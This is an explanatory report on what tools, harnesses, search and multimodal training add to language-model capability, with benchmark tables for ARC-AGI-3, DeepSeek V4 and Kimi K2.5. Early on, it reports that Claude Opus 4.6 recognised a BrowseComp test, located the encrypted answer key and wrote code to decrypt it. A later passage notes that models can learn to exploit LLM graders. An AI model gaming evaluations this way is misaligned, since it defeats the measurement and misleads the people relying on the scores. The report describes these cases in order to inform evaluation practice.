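Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), using this exam and two others. On about 3% of questions, search agents found a copy of the dataset that included the answers. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. A drop of that size would change the total score by less than a point, and even if every correct answer on those questions came from the leak, the effect could not exceed three points. Such leaks therefore can't explain a gain of 20 points, although blocking one site leaves copies elsewhere available.

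More capable models can get around stronger protection of test answers. BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of hard-to-find facts, encrypts its published answers. In 2026 Anthropic reported that on two BrowseComp questions, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was taking a test, identified which one, found the encrypted answers and wrote code to decrypt them. Blocking known sites would not reliably prevent this, so testers also need to review what the model did, usually with the help of another model.

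### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

The harness matters even when it offers no tools. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to succeed two sets of static puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that ten members of the public tried each game and at least two completed it on first sight.

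A model scores higher by using fewer actions. Its score for each level is (h / a)², up to a cap slightly above human performance, where h is the number of actions a good but not exceptional human player needed and a is the number the model needed. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needed 20 gets 25%, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones. At launch the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

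In July OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

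According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation replied that using one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, makes comparisons fair. In September the foundation began publishing scores from both its standard harness, in which the model selects which notes to carry forward, and a "provider adapter", which lets the model use the memory features its developer built for it. The table adds later results from the foundation's December announcement, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

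| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (easier public games, tested by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

A score near 100% required both a better model, GPT-6 Astra, and a better harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published when Astra came out, is therefore only partly right. In the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With similar memory features, Sol scored only 38.3%, and on easier games.

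ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also breaks down scores by how much the model reasons before it acts, a setting OpenAI lets users control. This breakdown suggests what the harness contributed. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features and reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. For these games, remembering earlier conclusions evidently helped more than extra thinking each turn. The memory features add no outside information or hints about the games, so the higher score seems a fair measure of what a customer would get from the product. The standard harness is better suited to ARC Prize's purpose, which is to find out how a model copes with minimal help.

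Harnesses that people design for particular games are much less informative. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built around a few of the games. In another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes software for running agents, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness and 30.16% without it. Such a score means little unless it comes from private games that the harness's designers had never seen.

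Some players do use tools in the ordinary sense. In a separate test with a code interpreter, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software for each game. It began a maze with guards by writing a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. "The Duck", a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python, won the first milestone prize in the foundation's open competition (ARC Prize, 2026). Its makers, Tufa Labs, later won the whole contest with a score of 72.56%. A small model with a good system around it can therefore do well in a narrow field, though Tufa Labs built its system for this one kind of game.

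### Programs and proofs that a machine can check

Search results can be wrong, and the model has to judge them itself. Other tools check whether the model has succeeded, and a system can use those checks to guide a search through possible solutions.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses a Gemini language model to improve programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and scores it. The system shows Gemini some of the best programs so far, and Gemini proposes changes. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the system adds the good ones to the collection it draws from in the next round. It also keeps some variety in the collection so that it doesn't get stuck making small improvements to a single idea. The stored programs improve while Gemini's parameters stay the same.

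AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 64 by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7² = 49. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve's method as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting in 56 years. The method also works on blocks of larger matrices, so the number of multiplications for two n × n matrices grows as n^2.792 (since log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792) instead of Strassen's n^2.807, though theorists know of methods with lower exponents.

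On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. Another of its programs sped up a central operation in Gemini's training by 23%, cutting total training time by 1%. Google reported these figures itself, but it uses the programs in its daily operations, which is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score.

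Google DeepMind also removed parts of the system one at a time on two of the mathematical tasks. The results got worse without the evolutionary loop, and also when the loop was kept but only a small language model proposed the changes.

In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can serve as the evaluator. A Lean proof is a kind of program, and a small core of the software accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and previously accepted results. If a step fails, Lean reports the line and what remains to be proved, which the model can use to try again. A model can use Lean this way while searching for a proof, or afterwards to confirm a finished one, as with the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs of 2026. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so people still have to read the statement and its definitions, but they don't have to read the proof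 itself, which can run to millions of lines.

A checker is valuable because it makes rare successes usable. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 500, but without a checker nobody knows which attempt to pick. With a perfect checker, the system can return an attempt that passes, so its success rate equals pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

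The checker must rarely accept wrong answers. If about 10 of 1,000 attempts are correct and the checker accepts all of them, but also accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, then about 10 incorrect answers will pass too, and an accepted answer will have only about a 50% chance of being correct.

### Do weaker models gain as much?

How much tools help depends on how capable the model already is, so they are not a wholly separate source of capability. Schick and colleagues repeated their experiment with smaller networks and found that models with fewer than about 775 million parameters did no better with tools than without. Models this small can't predict when a call would help or make use of the result.

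Above that level the pattern is less regular. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest score without tools but gained more from them than any of the American models did. A model with less stored knowledge can gain more from looking things up if it searches competently. On ARC-AGI-3, however, memory added 37 points for the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two were tested on different sets of games.

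Tools can also fail to help capable models. *Kimi K2.5* reports results on ZeroBench, a very hard test of image understanding. With tools, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 3% to 9% and Gemini 3 Pro from 8% to 12%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 9% to 7% and the open model Qwen3-VL from 4% to 3%. Changes of a point or two on such a small test may be noise, and GPT-5.2 returned no answer about a tenth of the time in Moonshot's vision tests. Still, search is of little use to a model that has misread the image, and these results don't show the large, consistent gains seen on the exam.

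Tools add capability that text-only scaling has not supplied, but how much they add depends on the model and on its training in using them. Techniques developed outside a model can also later become part of it. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique that outsiders used with GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too.

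### Tasks that nothing can check

Search helps even when no software can confirm the answer, as long as the information exists somewhere and the model can recognise a good source. The exam scores show this, because the model isn't told during the test whether its answers are right. Repeated trial and error does need software that can check each attempt. AlphaEvolve cannot start until somebody has written an evaluator, and nobody knows how to write one for a good legal strategy or a moving short story. According to the foundation's paper, current reasoning models can automate a field only if the pretrained model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on correctness.

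That condition looks too strict for everyday work, since people already use these models for drafting and advice. Developers train them for such tasks with a substitute for a checker. Moonshot, for example, has a language model grade answers to general requests on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and appearance. The model in training may learn to score well without giving good answers, so Moonshot uses several sets of grading criteria. This makes the grader harder to exploit, but the grader is still less reliable than Lean.

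## DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.5 before and after vision

Search engines and code interpreters return their results as text, so a model can use them without vision. Most leading models now also accept images, which helps with tasks that include pictures. It is less clear whether training on images makes a model better at other tasks. Two Chinese developers provided some evidence in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 as a text-only model and added vision to a version of it four months later. Moonshot turned a text-only model into Kimi K2.5 and published some of the experiments behind it.

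### A text-only model close to the leaders

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. The larger, V4-Pro, is a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's model card (2026) lists text as the model's only modality. The table compares V4-Pro with three American models that also accept images. All scores are at high reasoning settings and come from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

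| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.1% | 91.3% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 95.2% | 96.2% | 97.7% | 94.7% |
| Apex (harder mathematics) | 38.3% | 34.5% | 54.1% | 60.9% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 3,206 | not reported | 3,168 | 3,052 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 80.6% | 80.8% | not reported | 80.6% |
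| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 67.9% | 65.4% | 75.1% | 68.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 57.9% | 46.2% | 45.3% | 75.6% |

V4-Pro was about level with the others in programming and slightly behind in science, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were well ahead on the hardest mathematics. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed that of the best models by three to six months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the overall gap at about eight months.

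DeepSeek also had people compare V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 in a blind test on 30 Chinese office tasks. V4-Pro won or tied 63% of the time, but DeepSeek noted that the look of V4-Pro's presentation slides still needed a lot of work. V4-Pro cannot view the slides it makes, which is an obvious disadvantage, but DeepSeek did not report testing whether this caused the problem.

These results show that a model doesn't need images to do very well on text. DeepSeek also trained V4 with reinforcement learning and let it reason at length, so the results are not evidence for text-only scaling. With reasoning switched off, V4-Pro's score on the HMMT mathematics contest fell from 95.2% to 31.7%. The American models may also have had more compute or better data, so the results don't show that vision would have closed the remaining gap.

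OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023 allows a more direct comparison because it gives exam scores for GPT-4 with and without vision. Vision has little room to help on exams written mostly in words, and both versions scored 298 out of 400 on the American bar exam. In SAT mathematics, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 with vision and 690 without. The difference was larger on the quantitative part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, where it scored 163 out of 170 with vision and 157 without. But the version with vision also scored four points higher on the verbal part, which has no pictures, so part of the quantitative gain may be noise.

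### DeepSeek adds a vision encoder

On 21 August 2026 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental image-reading version of the smaller V4 model. According to *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, a guide from the makers of the model-running program vLLM, the added parts have about 0.5 billion parameters. That is less than 0.2% of the 284 billion in the language model they attach to.

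The main added part is a vision encoder, a separate transformer whose tokens are small squares of the image. A small network called an aligner converts the encoder's outputs into vectors of the size the language model uses for words. The language model processes these vectors in the same sequence as the surrounding text.

DeepSeek's next model, V4.1-Flash, has an encoder with the same number of layers and the same width. According to its technical report, the squares are 14 pixels wide, and the model merges each three-by-three block of squares into one image token, which covers 42 by 42 pixels. An image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels becomes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens, the maximum.

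DeepSeek compared Vision-Exp with V4-Flash-0731, a text-only version from three weeks earlier. Unsloth, which makes software for running and adapting open models, reposted the model card with these scores. The table adds the April preview of V4-Flash, with figures from NVIDIA, which hosts the model.

| Test | V4-Flash preview (April) | V4-Flash-0731 | Vision-Exp (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
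| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Cybergym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 75.3 |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 59.3 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| AutomationBench (public) | 10.8 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| ApexBench (includes images) | not reported | 26.2, images ignored | 36.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam (includes images) | 15.8 | 25.2, images ignored | 27.3 |

The first six tests are text-only and cover programming, computer security and office software. On a seventh text test, DSBench-Hard, the score rose from 59.6 to 63.6. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek debuts multimodal language model competitive with Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that Vision-Exp beat the older model on every text test except Cybergym. The average gain over the seven tests was 2.6 points.

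The published results do not show that vision caused that gain. According to the model card, Vision-Exp also went through "continued training", and the card does not specify how much of this used text. More text training can raise these scores a great deal by itself. V4-Flash-0731, which *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes as a fine-tune of the April model, has no vision either, yet it scored an average of 26 points higher than that model on the six text tests in the table. To isolate the effect of vision, DeepSeek would have to give a second copy of the model the same additional text training without the images. It has not published such a comparison.

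On the two tests with images, V4-Flash-0731 answered from the text alone, so the scores compare a model that can see images with one that can't. The 10-point gain on ApexBench is well above the gains on the text tests, and vision probably accounts for much of it. The gain on Agents' Last Exam is only 2.1 points, less than the average on the text tests, so vision may not have contributed to it. DeepSeek could measure how much seeing the images helps by running Vision-Exp again without them.

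Another experimental model connects V4-Flash-0731 to the vision encoder of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 without changing the language model's parameters. Text-only requests bypass the added parts, so adding vision cannot change the text scores. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision* reports a score of 54.56% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, and presents the model as a starting point for further training. Kimi K2.5, whose language model was trained on images, scored 84.3% on the same test.

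### V4.1-Flash trains on images from the start

In September DeepSeek replaced both versions of V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash. This time it included images from the start of the language model's pretraining, an approach called native multimodal pretraining. DeepSeek had already trained the vision encoder, first on about 47 billion image-caption pairs and then while attached to a small language model that it later discarded.

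The training data came to 45 trillion tokens. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the ratio of text-only to multimodal data was 7 to 1, so about 5.6 trillion tokens were multimodal. These include the words in web pages and PDFs that contain pictures. When DeepSeek had both plain-text and illustrated copies of a document, it kept the illustrated one.

Before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, V4.1-Flash roughly matched V4-Pro in many areas with a third as many parameters, excluding a large lookup table that DeepSeek counts separately. It scored 74.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, compared with 73.5% for V4-Pro and 68.3% for V4-Flash. On short factual questions, it scored 42.3%, well below V4-Pro's 55.2%. On MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, it scored 80.2%, below both V4 models.

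Again, too much changed at once to say what the images contributed. Compared with V4-Flash, V4.1-Flash has nearly twice as many parameters, 40% more training data, more recent code in that data and a redesigned network. DeepSeek's report includes no text-only version of V4.1-Flash for comparison. In its announcement, DeepSeek credited the benchmark results to new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning, and did not single out vision.

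Scores can change a lot even when a model's design stays the same. vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek changed only the parameter values in an October update, and the score on Terminal Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2% to 42.3%. This 11.1-point gain is about twice the largest gain on any text test when DeepSeek added vision to V4-Flash.

DeepSeek has nonetheless stopped selling its text-only models. It retired V4-Flash, and since 14 September it has been sending V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1 is ready. The new model is also cheaper to run, so we can't infer from the decision how much customers value vision. But DeepSeek apparently sees little reason to keep a separate model for text.

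### How Moonshot built Kimi K2.5

*Kimi K2.5* describes how Moonshot added vision to Kimi K2, a text-only mixture-of-experts model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token.

1. Moonshot trained a vision encoder to produce captions for images and videos, using a much smaller language model in place of Kimi K2. It then briefly trained the connection between the encoder and the full-size model.
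2. It took a copy of Kimi K2 from near the end of its pretraining and trained it, together with the encoder, on about 15 trillion more tokens. These mixed text with captioned images, illustrated documents, video and screenshots.
3. A shorter stage added long documents and long videos, and extended the context window to about 262,000 tokens.
4. Moonshot fine-tuned the model on worked examples that contained only text. Where a task called for manipulating an image, the examples did it by writing code.
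5. The model then practised on tasks that require sight, using reinforcement learning. Later rounds mixed text and image tasks.

In the fifth stage, software could score much of the model's work. For counting, the reward depended on how far the model's number was from the right one. For reading text in an image, the software counted how many characters would have to change to correct the answer. When the model had to mark an object's position, the software measured the overlap between the model's box and the right one.

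In the fourth stage, the model surprisingly learned to use tools on images from examples that contained no images. Adding examples with images gave much worse results in Moonshot's preliminary tests. Moonshot thinks this may be because good examples of that kind were scarce. It attributes the success of text-only fine-tuning to the second stage, in which the model had already learned to connect images with words, which would let skills practised in text carry over to images. The model still sometimes ignored the image it was asked about, and the reinforcement learning was meant to correct that.

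Moonshot calls Kimi K2.5 a native multimodal model, but its language model was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text before any images, so it falls somewhere between native multimodal pretraining and late fusion. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.5%, while Kimi K2 Thinking, a text-only reasoning model built on Kimi K2, scored 23.9%. On the February 2025 HMMT contest, the scores were 95.4% and 89.4%. But with its long second stage of training, Kimi K2.5 had received about twice as much pretraining, including more code, so it would probably have improved without any images.

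### Does practice with images improve text?

The most direct evidence for this possibility comes from Moonshot's tests of the model on text before and after reinforcement learning on images.

| Text test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.7% | 86.4% | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% | 2.1 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% | 2.2 |

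This comparison is stronger than DeepSeek's because only one stage of training separates the two columns, and that stage concentrated on images. It at least shows that the visual training did not make the model worse at text, a common worry when developers train a model on something new.

The gains on GPQA Diamond and LongBench v2 are small enough to be chance. If a model has probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so at a score of 85% the standard error is about 2.5 points, which is larger than the gain. LongBench v2 has 503 questions and a standard error of about 2.2 points. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and a standard error of only 0.3 points, so its gain of 1.7 points is very unlikely to be chance. These calculations assume one attempt per question, and averaging several attempts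 would reduce the error somewhat.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from vision. Many of the practice tasks were mathematics and science problems that used a picture, and solving them exercises the same reasoning as solving problems in words. Practice on text problems with the same amount of compute might have improved the model just as much, or more. The main text of Moonshot's report describes no such run. Moonshot's explanation is that the practice reduced the model's uncertainty when extracting structured information, for example when counting. That is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis without a matched run on text.

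### When to add images, and how many

Moonshot ran a controlled comparison of when to introduce images during pretraining. It trained three models on the same total amounts of text and visual data. Images were introduced at the beginning for one model, at the halfway point for another, and only in the last fifth of training for the third.

| Images start after | Share of images from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
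|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% of training | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% of training | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The image shares differ so that each model trains on the same total number of images. Training on 10% images throughout gives the same total as training on 20% images for half of the run or 50% for a fifth of it, because 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

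Introducing images early gave the best results in every column but one, where it trailed by a tenth of a point. Its advantage over introducing them late was 4.8 points in visual reasoning and 2.4 points in text knowledge. In text reasoning and code, the advantage was less than a point, which may be noise. Text knowledge may have benefited because a model that starts late has to absorb many images at once, which disrupts what it has already learned about text.

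The experiment shows that it is better to introduce images early than late, but not whether images help at all, because all three models saw the same number of them. Testing that more important question would have required a fourth model trained only on text. The developer could replace the images with more text, to see which is the better use of compute, or leave them out, to see whether they add anything to the existing text.

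Moonshot did not fully follow its own advice when it built Kimi K2.5. It introduced images about halfway through the model's roughly 30 trillion tokens of pretraining, which is closest to the middle row of the table. Reusing Kimi K2 saved Moonshot from repeating 15 trillion tokens of training, and the table suggests that introducing images at that point lowered quality only modestly.

### Charts, documents and computer screens

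The case for vision is much simpler for tasks that depend on information in an image. DeepSeek's results table for V4.1-Flash has no entries for V4-Pro or V4-Flash on its three visual tests. On Chartography, a test of reading professional charts, V4.1-Flash scored 78.9% with tools. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 79.9% and Kimi K3 68.1%. On BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, the four models scored between 85.7% and 94.1%.

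Text-only models can handle some documents with the help of separate software, which can turn a clean scan into text but may lose the layout of a form or the meaning of a diagram. On OmniDocBench, which tests how accurately a system converts whole pages into text, Kimi K2.5 scored 88.8% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.5%. Before fine-tuning, V4.1-Flash scored 95.6% on DocVQA, an older test of questions about scanned documents.

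Vision also lets a model check its own work. V4.1-Flash can write the code for a web page, look at a screenshot of the result and fix any mistakes. A text-only model can check whether the code runs, but it can't easily detect when a button covers the heading.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld, the standard test of how well a model operates a computer through its screen. Its 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, run on real operating systems. At each step the model receives a view of the screen and replies with a mouse or keyboard action. A script then checks the final result, for example by inspecting the saved file.

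The view can be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text description that programs provide for blind users' screen readers. The tree lists the names and positions of buttons, menus and text fields. In the original experiments, GPT-4 completed about 12% of the tasks from the accessibility tree. The version of GPT-4 with vision completed about 5% from screenshots alone and about 12% when given both. People completed about 72%. Models in 2024 often understood what was on the screen but could not work out exactly where to click, and the tree gave them the coordinates.

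Models have since become far better at working from screenshots. In February 2026 Moonshot reported that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 66.3% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. Kimi K2.5 completed 63.3% using only actions in the graphical interface, and the open model Qwen3-VL completed 38.1%. These scores show that screenshots are now enough for most of the tasks, although the models and the test have both changed too much since 2024 for a fair comparison with the accessibility tree. Screenshots also work for the many programs that provide an incomplete tree or none.

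Understanding images is not enough to operate a computer well. In the same table, GPT-5.2 scored only 8.6% on OSWorld-Verified and Gemini 3 Pro 20.7%, although both did slightly better than Kimi K2.5 on MMMU-Pro, a hard test of questions with pictures. Moonshot ran both models itself, and its set-up may not have suited them. Kimi K2.5 probably also benefited from training that included screenshots of operating systems.

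Not all computer work requires vision, either. V4-Pro completed two thirds of the tasks on Terminal Bench 2.0 by typing commands, and a model can usually control a program more easily through a text interface if there is one. Vision matters most for software that has only a graphical interface.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

Google has described its Gemini models as natively multimodal since the first version in 2023, but it gives more detail about its smaller open models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that has no separate encoder and takes in image patches and 40-millisecond pieces of sound directly. Other developers can learn from the report how to build such a model, but not how much the images and sound improved its work with text.

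OpenAI's exam scores for GPT-4 are still the closest any of the three companies has come to a public comparison with and without vision. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method in the same report, so readers cannot tell how the two versions differed. Anthropic's system cards give Claude's scores on visual tests but do not break down the training data into text and images.

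None of the three appears to have published a comparison between a leading model and an otherwise identical one trained without images, or even text scores from before and after visual training, as Moonshot did. They may well have run such experiments privately, since they have to decide how much of an expensive training run to devote to images. The public evidence comes mainly from smaller models trained from scratch on different mixtures of data.

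## Training one model from scratch on text, images and video

DeepSeek and Moonshot changed too many things between versions of their models for anyone to tell how training on images affected the text scores. Controlled comparisons are possible with smaller models, and in 2026 two groups ran many of them, one at Meta and New York University and the other at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Both trained their language networks from scratch so that earlier training on text could not affect the results. In both sets of experiments, training on images neither helped nor hurt a model's general ability with text very much, though it may have improved the model's spatial reasoning.

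### Predicting words and pictures with one network

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained a single transformer both to write text and to generate images. For text it uses the ordinary next-token loss:

L_text = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Images need a different method, because an image patch is a vector of continuous numbers and there is no fixed vocabulary of patches to choose from. Tong and colleagues used flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise gradually into an image.

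1. The training program takes the vectors of a real image, z₀, and draws random noise of the same size, ε.
2. It picks a random number t between 0 and 1 and blends the two: z_t = (1 − t)ε + t·z₀. At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the image.
3. The network reads the blend, together with any text and images that come before it, and predicts the velocity, which is the change that leads from the noise to the image. The right answer is z₀ − ε.
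4. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over many images and values of t:

L_image = average of ‖predicted velocity − (z₀ − ε)‖²

Suppose an image is the single number 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At t = 0.25, the blend is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the correct velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8, which is the image. A real network does not have the final image when it starts generating, so it takes 25 small steps and predicts the velocity again at each one.

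The training program minimises a weighted sum of the text and image losses, L = L_text + 3·L_image. The network receives video as still frames, one per second, and learns to generate each frame from the previous ones.

Tong and colleagues trained only the transformer from scratch. It receives images through SigLIP 2, a vision encoder that other researchers had already trained and that Tong's team kept frozen. They also tried feeding in raw pixels. That worked well for text and nearly as well for answering questions about pictures, but the generated images were worse.

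### Video, captions and the loss on text

The main comparison used copies of a model with 1.5 billion active parameters. Tong and colleagues trained one copy on 520 billion tokens of web text, and the others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, of captioned images, or of a mixture that also included recordings of robots moving around. They then measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 13 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

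On held-out web text, the model also trained on video did slightly better than the text-only model, while the one also trained on captioned images did slightly worse. On a set of in-house notes, which resembled the training text less, every model trained on a mixture did slightly worse than the text-only model.

Tong and colleagues attribute the harm to the captions. They measured how far the wording of each set of captions was from ordinary web text. The distance was 0.196 for captions from the web, 0.215 for captions from a stock photo library and 0.286 for captions rewritten by another model. The farther a set was from web text, the more it worsened the loss on text. Three sets are weak evidence for a correlation, but the video result supports the same explanation, since raw video has no captions and did not cause this harm. The conference summary of *Beyond Language Modeling* also describes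 the wording of captions as a bigger cause than the images themselves.

The comparison holds the amount of text fixed while doubling the compute. A developer could instead have used the extra compute to train on more text. By the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, going from 520 billion to 1.04 trillion text tokens would lower the loss of a model this size by about 0.024. Adding video did not come close to guaranteeing that reduction. Images are therefore a poor use of compute for a developer who has plenty of text and cares only about text performance, but they look much better once good text runs out, because they add new abilities with almost no loss of text ability.

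In a separate set of runs at 10²¹ operations, a dense model trained on both kinds of data had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for a text-only model. With mixture-of-experts models, the text-only model did better, at 12.0 compared with 12.3. Both gaps are about 0.02 in loss but in opposite directions, so the true effect of training on both kinds of data is probably close to zero.

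An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan et al., 2023), gave reason to expect worse results. It found that different kinds of data can compete for a network's capacity as well as help one another. Its formula takes the average of the losses that two kinds of data would reach separately, subtracts a fixed amount for synergy, and adds a penalty for competition that shrinks as the model and dataset grow. According to this formula, mixed training hurts small models and helps large enough ones.

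Tong and colleagues argue that much of the competition between text and images comes from the design of the network. In a plain transformer, words and image patches pass through the same feed-forward blocks. When they gave each its own blocks, perplexity on text fell from 15.93 to 15.13 with no increase in computation per token. This lowered the loss by 0.05, more than twice the gaps between text-only and mixed training. Some of the improvement may be due to the model's size, since the second set of blocks raised the total from 1.5 to 2.3 billion parameters.

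Benefits of text for image generation were easier to find than benefits in the other direction. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of captioned images. For any given number of image tokens, adding text made the generated images better. This makes sense because the test gives the model a written description of each picture, and a model that reads better will follow the description better.

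### Practising on something else

Tong and colleagues compared training a model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures with training it on 20 billion tokens of those questions and 80 billion tokens of other data. The mixtures made the model better at answering questions about pictures, whether the other data was unlabelled video, captioned images or plain text. Because plain text also helped, the result is stronger evidence for training on broad data than for training on images in particular.

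They found the same pattern when they had the model predict what a moving robot would see. The model takes four frames from the robot's camera and a movement, written as ordinary text with numbers for the distance and the turn, and generates the next view. In the test, a planning program proposes 120 series of movements, the model predicts the outcome of each, and the program picks those predicted to end nearest to a goal image. The error is the distance between the planned route and the one the robot actually took.

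A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion tokens of other material planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data. Of the other material, raw video helped most. When the total was fixed at 200 billion tokens and the share of navigation data varied from 0.1% to 25%, the error stopped improving noticeably at about 1%, or 2 billion tokens.

If that holds generally, it matters a lot for robotics, where recordings are scarce but video is plentiful. However, the other 99% included video clips with written descriptions of the actions in them, which also teach a model to connect an instruction with a change of view. The test also used recorded routes from a single collection, and no robot drove the planned routes.

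### Why images call for more data

The Chinchilla advice for text is to increase model size and dataset size in equal proportion. Tong and colleagues repeated that analysis for a model trained on both text and images. At each compute budget C, they trained models of several sizes and found which size gave the lowest loss on text and which gave the lowest loss on images. They then fitted the best model size as N ∝ C^a and the best number of training tokens as D ∝ C^b, where a + b = 1 because compute is proportional to N times D.

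For language in a dense model, a was 0.47 and b was 0.53, close to Chinchilla's even split. For vision, they were 0.37 and 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best model for language would train on 3.4 times as many tokens (10^0.53), and the best model for vision on 4.3 times as many (10^0.63).

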